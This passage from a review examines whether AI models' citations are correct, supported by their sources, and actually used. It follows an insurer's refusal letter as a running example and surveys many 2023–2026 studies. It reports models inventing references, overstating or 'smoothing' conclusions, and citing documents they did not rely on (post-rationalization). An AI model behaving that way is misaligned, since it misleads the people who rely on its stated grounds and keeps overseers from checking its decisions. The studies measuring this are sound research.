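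The table gives their results as percentages for plain retrieval and for an "advanced" method of each type. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain general questions, REASONS covers citations in scientific papers, and FEVER contains claims to verify.

| Dataset and method | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, plain retrieval | 32 | 34 | 34 | 62 |
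| ALCE, advanced | 21 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| LongBench-Cite, plain retrieval | 17 | 9 | 58 | 78 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 12 | 12 | 65 | 78 |
| REASONS, plain retrieval | 28 | 27 | 80 | 81 |
| REASONS, advanced | 27 | 26 | 97 | 99 |
| FEVER, plain retrieval | 77 | 67 | 70 | 75 |
| FEVER, advanced | 94 | 77 | 27 | 74 |

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most. Citing afterwards had better coverage in every comparison, but the evidence that it is more correct is weaker. The advanced methods differ in more than timing, because the one that cites afterwards also verifies its citations. Plain retrieval is a fairer comparison, and with it, citing during writing was more correct on three of the four datasets.

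Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. Coverage and R have almost the same definition, yet on REASONS the advanced method that adds citations afterwards has a coverage of 99% and an R of only 28%. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards without retrieval scored 88% for correctness, far above every method with retrieval, although the paper describes retrieval as the main factor in quality.

More importantly for the refused customer, the study compared citations with reference answers and did not test whether a source had influenced the model. An insurer could reasonably follow the recommendation to help handlers find the relevant clauses quickly, but the recommended design cannot show why the model refused the claim.

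### Inside one model

A citation that a model adds while writing could in principle reflect where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computation that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave the model one short document and a simple question, such as the capital of Uganda, and instructed it to add "[1]" only if the document contained relevant information. They ran each question twice, once with a document that stated the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a document that stated an unrelated fact in the same form.

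Researchers have used activation patching to find the parts of a model responsible for a citation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations for every token. A researcher copies some of these activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. A mechanic could find a faulty part in a similar way, by swapping parts between a car that starts and an identical one that doesn't until the fault moves.

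van Dort and Heuss measured the effect at the point where the model had written "Kampala" and could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If d is the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop, the score for a patch is

score = (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted),

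where "clean" is the run with the relevant document and "corrupted" is the run with the unrelated one. Suppose d is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises d to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. That component has restored half of the preference for citing.

The patches revealed a rough chain of events:

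1. In the earliest layer, the model processes "Uganda" in the document and passes a signal to "Uganda" in the question. The question is word for word the same in both runs, but swapping the activations at this one word was enough to restore or break the citation.
2. In layers 10 to 20, many components seem to check whether several conditions hold together. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring any single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.
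3. In later layers, other components raise the bracket's score above that of the full stop.

The measure can't always show whether a late component promotes the citation or merely discourages the model from ending the sentence.

van Dort and Heuss then changed the strength of the components they had found. Multiplying the output of one set by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Reducing another set to 0.6 of its normal strength suppressed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, at a small cost in correct answers. Thirteen cases is a small sample. When they strengthened the components across the whole dataset, correct citations increased, but so did unwarranted ones. The components therefore behave partly like a dial for how readily the model cites.

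On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the improvement was much smaller in absolute terms. Van Dort and Heuss counted a success only if the model cited every necessary document and no others. The success rate rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, although formatting differences probably hid some successes.

### Does citing run beside answering?

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of "Kampala" was not among the strongest influences on its decision to cite, as it should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They therefore suggest that a separate process, based largely on matching names, may decide on the citation while the model produces the answer in some other way. Similarly, the insurer's model might cite clause 4.2 because the claim and the clause both mention leaks, even if something else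 caused the refusal.

Van Dort and Heuss easily restored citations without changing answers, which fits this idea. But strengthening the same components on HotpotQA also raised the share of correct answers from 0.55 to 0.64, which suggests that citing and answering rely on some of the same components. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not measure the overlap.

The test pairs may also make the model look more superficial than it is. The unrelated documents were random facts about other subjects, so matching names was enough to recognise the relevant document. A document about Uganda that never mentions its capital would have been a harder test. The main experiments covered one small model, one document at a time and answers of a few words, whereas a decision on an insurance claim involves many pages and some judgement.

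*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied longer reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. It measured activity in the components that supply much of a model's stored knowledge, and found more activity for correct citations than for incorrect ones. A reviewer therefore cannot treat signs that a model used stored knowledge as proof of a bad citation, since the model may be using that knowledge to confirm what the documents say. About two-thirds of the citations that the paper's best detector for the larger model flagged as false were correct.

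Larger models also tend to cite the document that contains the words of the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions whose answers depended on a chain of documents, and most models were much better at citing the last document, which stated the answer, than the earlier ones that led to it. On one such dataset, GPT-5.2 cited only 87% of the evidence needed even when it answered correctly. The answer to a yes-or-no question never appears word for word in the source, yet most models still cited the right document for these questions almost every time, so they must be doing more than matching the words of the answer.

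## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

A reviewer can check whether clause 4.2 supports a statement in the refusal letter by comparing the two, without knowing when or why the model chose that clause. But in published results for recent systems, the share of statements supported by their sources ranges from 7% to 78%, partly because researchers count different things.

### Citation recall and precision

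Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into statements.
2. Match each statement with its citations.
3. Fetch the cited sources.
4. Decide whether the sources entail the statement.

A source entails a statement if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked human raters whether they would affirm "according to the cited pages, X," where X is the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

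Suppose the insurer's model writes a longer letter with five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | Do they fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes gradual leaks. | Clause 4.2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The plumber found corrosion, and you reported the leak on 3 March. | Plumber's report; claims database | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| The policy covers burst pipes. | Clause 4.1; clause 4.2 | Yes, clause 4.1 does | 1 of 2 |
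| The leak had lasted six months. | Plumber's report, which mentions "several weeks" | No | 0 of 1 |
| You must have your pipes inspected every year. | None | No | None |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. In the second row, each source supports only half of the sentence. Liu and colleagues count such partial citations if together they support the whole statement and none does so alone. The two scores reflect different faults, so a letter that cited every clause after every sentence would have high recall but low precision.

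Definitions vary between papers. Liu and colleagues want a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", while *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) exempts common knowledge and linking sentences. Some researchers split sentences into single claims, which would turn the second row into two claims and raise the letter's recall to 4/6. Saxena and colleagues used "recall" to mean the share of citations in a reference list that the model found.

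In 2023, Liu and colleagues had human raters check the citations given by four AI search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which replaced human raters with an automatic entailment checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a statement. The checker was right on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements.

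### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. It gave the agents 130 research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, yet its sources supported only 48% of its cited claims.

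Onweller and colleagues found that two models' results got worse when the models were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but the study tested only two models, and their pass rates fell by very different amounts.

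The method may also have lowered the scores:

- For the relevance check, the judge model saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The description of the fact check mentions only "the retrieved source", so it is unclear whether the same limit applied. If it did, any claim whose evidence came later on the page would have failed.
- The judge had to fail a claim if the evidence was absent or uncertain.
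- A citation at the end of a passage counted as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model may not have meant it to cover.

Developers have also released newer models since the test. The gap between relevance and support is probably real, because it appeared for every model, but 39% and 77% are not precise estimates of how often citations are right.

### Everyday conversations

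Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ordinary use through 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran 1,000 prompts from these conversations through the companies' programming interfaces. About 49,000 of the 845,000 exchanges in the donated conversations involved a web search. Nearly nine in ten of those came from ChatGPT, so the results for the other services are based on much less data.

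They split the answers into single claims and looked for support for each one, first in the citation next to it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the search had returned but the model had not cited. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited pages supported another 14% to 53% of claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages.

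A reader who checks only the adjacent citation could therefore reject many claims that other pages in the search results support. Similarly, if an insurer's letter gives the right deadline but cites clause 4.2 instead of clause 4.5, the customer can't verify the deadline from the letter. Even when an uncited page supports a claim, the model may have learned the fact in training rather than taken it from that page.

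A buyer can't conclude from "48%" in one study and "46%" in the other that two products are equally reliable, because the studies used different measures, tasks and judge models. Onweller and colleagues checked whether each citation supported its sentence, which is closer to precision. Amani and colleagues checked whether each claim had a citation that supported it, which is closer to recall, so a claim with no citation nearby counted as a failure. One group instructed agents to write cited research reports, while the other mostly observed people asking about travel, shopping and other topics.

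### How accurate are judge models?

Nearly all of these numbers depend on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The team, which shares members with Onweller's, built a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerated numbers. Six models labelled each of the resulting 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the disputed ones. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, because the test was deliberately hard.

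The judges' F1 scores for factual support, which combine precision and recall at identifying good citations, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The differences between judges were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The judges differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini also accepted about 14% of the bad citations, and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

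These differences can change a product's score considerably. Suppose 70% of the citations in a report are good. If the same error rates applied, GPT-5.4-mini would pass

0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 62%

of the citations, and GPT-OSS-120B would pass only

0.70 × 0.53 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 38%.

A strict judge could therefore partly explain the low scores that Onweller and colleagues report. It would be less likely to explain the differences between the models they tested if the same judge graded them all. The error rates come from one artificial report, so they are not a basis for correcting scores from elsewhere.

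Other studies report higher agreement between judges and people, usually on easier or smaller samples. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" more strictly. Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement, but they checked only 30 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 78% to 98%. Their three human annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time. Some of the disagreement between judges and people therefore arises because the question may not have a clear answer.

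Vendors may also quote accuracy on a different task. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.1% accuracy for its system, close to the human score of 69.2%. Its benchmark tests whether the system can identify the paper that a human author cited in a given passage. A judge for the insurer would already have the clause cited in the letter and would need to check whether it supports the statement.

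### Four kinds of failure

A single score also hides what went wrong. The insurer's letter could fail in at least four ways:

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No such source | The letter cites clause 4.9, which doesn't exist | Look up the source |
| Wrong source | The letter cites clause 4.2 for the reporting deadline, which is in clause 4.5 | Read the cited passage |
| Overstated source | "The leak had lasted six months", where the plumber wrote "several weeks" | Compare the exact wording |
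| Omitted exception | The letter cites clause 4.2 for the exclusion and leaves out clause 4.5 | Read the rest of the policy |

The faults in the upper rows are easier for software to find.

### Sources that don't exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses from ten models and agents. If an address did not work, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the address as invented if the archive had no copy, and otherwise as a page that had gone offline. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. Including pages that had gone offline, 5% to 18% did not work. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

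Amani and colleagues drew the same distinction and classed only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as invented. They studied everyday use and mostly newer models, while the highest rate in Rao and colleagues' study, 13%, came from an older Google research agent that cited 113 addresses per question. Rao and colleagues also found that when three models could check their links with a small program and replace the bad ones, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were broken.

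Models invent more references when they can't search. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 by asking it to suggest, from memory, 20 references for each of 1,000 scientific papers. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references could be matched to a real publication, compared with 84.8% at high effort. A failed match doesn't prove that a reference is fake, because the databases used for matching have gaps and the model may have garbled a real paper's title.

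Invented references have also reached the scientific literature. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues, who searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

When fakes are this rare, a checker's mistakes can outnumber them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The true rate was about 0.14%, and most of the supposed fakes came from errors in how the software extracted and classified references. At that rate, 10,000 references contain about 14 fakes. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references would flag about 100 of them, so about seven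 out of eight flagged references would be genuine.

An insurer can check citations more easily because it knows every clause in its policy. Software can reject a citation to a nonexistent clause, such as 4.9, before anyone reads the letter.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that had answered questions from 28 online expert communities. A judge rated how well each sentence matched the cited page on a five-point scale, with intermediate levels for faults such as a missing qualification. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence distorted its source. Most sentences were either fully supported or not supported at all. The judge agreed well with human annotators, but the researchers could retrieve pages for only 63% of the original citations.

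A page can also support a statement but be a poor authority for it, like a personal blog cited for medical advice. Seo and colleagues put 27.1% of citations in this category. The models that represented their sources most accurately often didn't choose the best ones. GPT-5 used unsuitable types of source only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations, compared with 30% and 12% for a Claude Haiku model. In an insurance case, the equivalent would be the letter accurately quoting the sales brochure when it should have cited the policy.

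Models exaggerate more often when they draw conclusions from several sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. They searched all the documents each report cited, once for evidence that supported the conclusion and once for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then rated the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

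On their largest set of questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, as did about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. They describe three recurring patterns:

- **Unsupported composition:** the model combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested.
- **Scope expansion:** it turns a result from one setting into a general rule.
- **Premature closure:** it uses words such as "definitively proves" when the question is still open.

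These scores are uncertain. On 73 claims, the judge and a human annotator gave exactly the same score 56% of the time, about as often as two human annotators did. The annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or higher. Serious smoothing may therefore be less common than the scores suggest, but even after a large correction it would still be common in the worst systems.

One likely cause is that the agents often hadn't read the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and otherwise relied on short extracts from the search results, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions with a score of 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced the share nearly as much.

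### Quoting too little

Insurance decisions usually rely on a fixed set of documents instead of the open web. The closest test of this setting is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which fourteen models answered 222 questions using four medical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a judge that saw only the question, the claim and its quotations decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim.

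Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Full support was more common for GPT-5.4, at 75.6%, and highest for the smaller GPT-5 mini, at 78.3%. Most of Opus 5's other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guideline had usually supported the model's claim, but the model had quoted too little of the guideline.

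The insurer's model might similarly write that the policy excludes gradual leaks from pipes and appliances, but quote only the words "gradual leaks". The statement is correct, and a handler with the policy open could confirm it in seconds, although a customer who has only the letter could not. A low score under such a strict standard should therefore be investigated before anyone concludes that the model is making things up.

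### Which agent introduced the error?

Some research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A citation can go missing at any handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, therefore compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. They distinguished four errors:

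- The agent made a statement that its input did not support.
- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It used input with a citation but left the citation out.
- It kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

In a test of three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Most were missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were unsupported statements. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of the researchers' sentences never reach the final report. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation,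 the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, which is good enough to guide repairs but not to decide an individual case. One small repair, giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of tasks. Another, telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, worked about as well.

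### A correct citation that still misleads

None of these scores reliably detects the omitted exception. A refusal letter with the single statement "the policy excludes gradual leaks", cited to clause 4.2, scores 100% on both recall and precision even if clause 4.5 restores the customer's cover.

The same thing can happen if the letter goes further and states, "Your policy does not cover this leak", citing clause 4.2 and the plumber's finding that the leak was gradual. A judge given only those two sources would probably accept the statement, but it should reject it if also given clause 4.5 and the reporting date. Exclusions have exceptions, so more text can overturn a conclusion that seemed to follow from the cited clause.

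The method that Singha Roy and colleagues used comes closest to catching this, because it looks for evidence against a claim, but it searches only the documents that the report cites. If the insurer treats the whole policy as the cited document, the search can find the exception in clause 4.5. If the insurer treats only clause 4.2 as the document, as a system with precise citations might, the search will miss the exception. Citations to short passages make a statement quicker to verify, but they also make it easier to overlook what the passage leaves out.

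Including the exception doesn't raise the model's recall or precision either. A letter that cites both clauses and correctly explains why clause 4.5 doesn't apply can score no higher than one that never mentions it.

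## Did the model use the source it cites?

Researchers test whether a source that supports an answer also influenced it by changing the documents in the model's context, rerunning the model and checking whether the answer or the citation changes. Published rates of unfaithful citation range from 1% to 57%, largely because researchers changed and counted different things.

### A definition and two conditions

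Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as a link between a statement in the answer and a document. The statement can be a single word, so they distinguish it from the full claim behind it. In an answer about penguins, a model attached its citation to the word "tallest", but the claim was that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. They call a citation faithful if it meets three requirements:

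1. The document was among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

Only the cited document's causal effect on the answer leaves no evidence in the trace or the documents. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes the answer from Document 1 and cites it has given a faithful citation. A model that answers from parametric memory and then looks for a document that agrees will probably also write "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]". The text reveals this post-rationalization only if the model cites Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there.

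Since nobody has a single test for the causal requirement, Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that every faithful citation should meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, from other evidence or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

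A citation could meet both conditions and still be unfaithful. Failures of the condition on altered information are also hard to detect from outside the model. A model that still answers "Berlin" after the edit may have switched to its memory, which the condition allows. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested only the condition on irrelevant documents.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

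They used Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters that the company trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real queries that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited its sources.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
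3. They reran the model with the doctored document in its context.
4. They checked whether the model now cited that document for the same phrase.

For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article alongside its two original sources.

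When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% (290 of 525) for documents it had cited for other statements. These totals exclude the roughly one-third of reruns in which the original phrase did not reappear in the answer.

A planted phrase might turn an irrelevant document into real evidence. To check, Wallat and colleagues reran the cases in which the model had cited the doctored document, giving it only that document. The model reproduced the phrase in only 14% to 21% of them, so most of the documents probably didn't contain the claim. However, it also failed to reproduce the phrase more than half the time when given only the sources it had originally cited. Its output was evidently sensitive to any change in the context, so it is important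 to know what the model would have done without the planted phrase.

### The missing control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with that comparison. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and planted four consecutive words from each cited sentence. Their measure is

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | no phrase planted).

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages for being cited, so the model cited them in 100% of cases without the planted phrase, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer. With the phrase, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, that rate would look like widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the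 sentence that the phrase came from, planting it raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although only one of the four datasets was large enough for a reliable estimate.

The 55% for Command R+ doesn't have this particular fault, since Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement.

For relevant passages that the answer had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original context, and Khan and Bhuyan had set the model always to pick the most probable token, so it would write its original answer again. Their main results therefore need no subtraction:

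| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that followed the phrase | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

RAGTruth has different passages and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference lowered the rate. Either way, a model's rate can change from one collection of documents to another, so an insurer can't assume that 14%, or 3%, applies to its policies.

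On Natural Questions, the two experiments got similar results for random documents (12% and 11%) but very different results for relevant but uncited ones (57% and 14%). The citation format may be part of the reason. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, and cited three on average, so it could add the doctored document to its list. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the doctored document only by dropping its original source. A model is more likely to add a document on the right topic than a random one, which would explain why the gap appears only for relevant documents. The experiments also used different models and handled reruns in which the phrase disappeared differently.

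### Why 57% is not the share of unfaithful citations

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized. The abstract by Wallat and colleagues also describes 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but their conclusion more carefully describes it as a share of the planted phrases. The experiment measured how often a model cites a document that somebody has doctored to attract a citation, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary documents.

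A case from Khan and Bhuyan shows that a change in citation reveals little about the original citation. Their model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

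The move shows that the choice of citation depends on wording, which fits van Dort and Heuss's evidence that a small model cites largely by matching names. It doesn't show where the model got "Heath Ledger" in the first run. The model may have taken the name from the Ledger article and matched words only when choosing which number to print, in which case the original citation was faithful. The test could just as easily count an unfaithful citation as sound, if a model answered from memory, cited the Ledger article because it fit best, and was unaffected by the planted phrase. The 14% rate could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of unfaithful citations in general.

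Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the doctored passage because it was following instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the doctored passage did contain the words of the claim. In a summary that already mentions the Joker, for example, "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the claim. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

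### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked again. They concluded that the model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the new answer contained both numbers or neither.

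One model wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, because the passages it used had been edited to give that year. The answer is obviously wrong, but it is faithful to its source. When asked about *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model gave the correct year, 1977, but cited passages that had been edited to give 1952.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model family mattered as well as the size. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A citation therefore did not show that the model had relied on the document.

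These rates also depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the passages' titles, which still showed the true year, and fixing this roughly halved the rates. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model should reject an impossible date, so the test partly measures how readily a model rejects bad evidence. In a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number, gave the one it had learned in training and added that the source seemed wrong.

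Abbas and colleagues also gave the edited passages to automatic entailment checkers, which did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a check for support. That is right for ordinary documents, but it can't explain this result, because none of the cited passages contained the remembered number after the edit. A competent checker should have rejected those citations, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these checkers were weak than that checking support has limits.

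An insurance decision depends on applying a rule, which is harder to edit than a year. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the nearest equivalent test on legal questions. They kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one. For example, they might ask whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had violated the right to private life, and then whether the staff had violated the ban on torture. The seven open models tested named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. After the swap, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases involving European human rights law or US Supreme Court opinions, and in 43% to 50% of those involving confidentiality agreements.

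A model can be right to keep its verdict when the authority is swapped, because the same facts can violate both rules or neither. A verdict can also change for reasons other than reliance on the authority. On one of the human rights comparisons, merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, while swapping the authority changed 31% to 59%. The verdicts changed least, in 0% to 22% of cases, on a task where Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text intact. A model that had understood that text had little reason to change its answer. With only about 30 cases per comparison, the study supports the general conclusion that naming an authority is weak evidence of relying on it, but not a precise rate.

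### When memory and document agree

Most ordinary citations present a harder problem, because the model could have produced the claim from either source. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two marksmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, the victim would have died without either one, so asking "would it have happened anyway?" seems to clear them both. The table shows how the same difficulty affects tests on the Berlin example:

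| Where the model can find the answer | Document unchanged | Document removed | Document edited to name Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the document | Berlin | A guess or no answer | Bonn |
| Only in memory, because it ignores the document | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| In both, and the document wins a conflict | Berlin | Berlin | Bonn |
| In both, and memory wins a conflict | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

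If the model can answer from memory, removing the cited document leaves the answer unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the document was irrelevant. Editing the document to contradict the model's memory is more informative, because it shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. But it doesn't show which source the model used in the original run, where the two agreed and the model may have drawn on both.

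Abbas and colleagues give some idea of how often this happens. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any documents for 220 of 425 claims. When the passages contradicted that number, the model followed the passages for 191 of those claims and gave the number from memory for 29. Having the fact in memory made the model more likely to ignore the passages, but it still usually followed them.

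The definition by Wallat and colleagues doesn't settle whether a document "causally affected" a claim that the model would have made from memory anyway. On a strict reading, the document counts only if the model would not have made the claim without it. On a looser reading, it is enough that the document made the claim more likely or that the model's internal computation drew on it. The choice matters for the refused customer because the model might have written the same sentence about gradual leaks without clause 4.2. If so, an insurer using the strict reading would have to call the citation unfaithful, even if the model had read the clause and would have followed a different version of it.

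### Removing passages and measuring probabilities

A model's wording can stay the same while its probability falls, so researchers often measure the probability instead of waiting for the answer to change. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this contributive attribution, because it looks for what led the model to a statement and not for what supports it. If C is the context, Q the question and R the response, the effect of removing a passage s is

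drop(s) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q).

Suppose removing clause 4.2 lowers the probability that the model writes "the policy excludes gradual leaks" from 0.80 to 0.20. The natural log of the probability then falls by log 4, or about 1.39. If the model would probably write the sentence from memory anyway, the probability might fall only to 0.76, which lowers its log by about 0.05.

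Removing every sentence of a long context one at a time takes many runs. ContextCite instead removes random selections of sentences, each time recording the probability f(v) that the model would give the same response. The list v has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one removed. Software then fits a simple formula,

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

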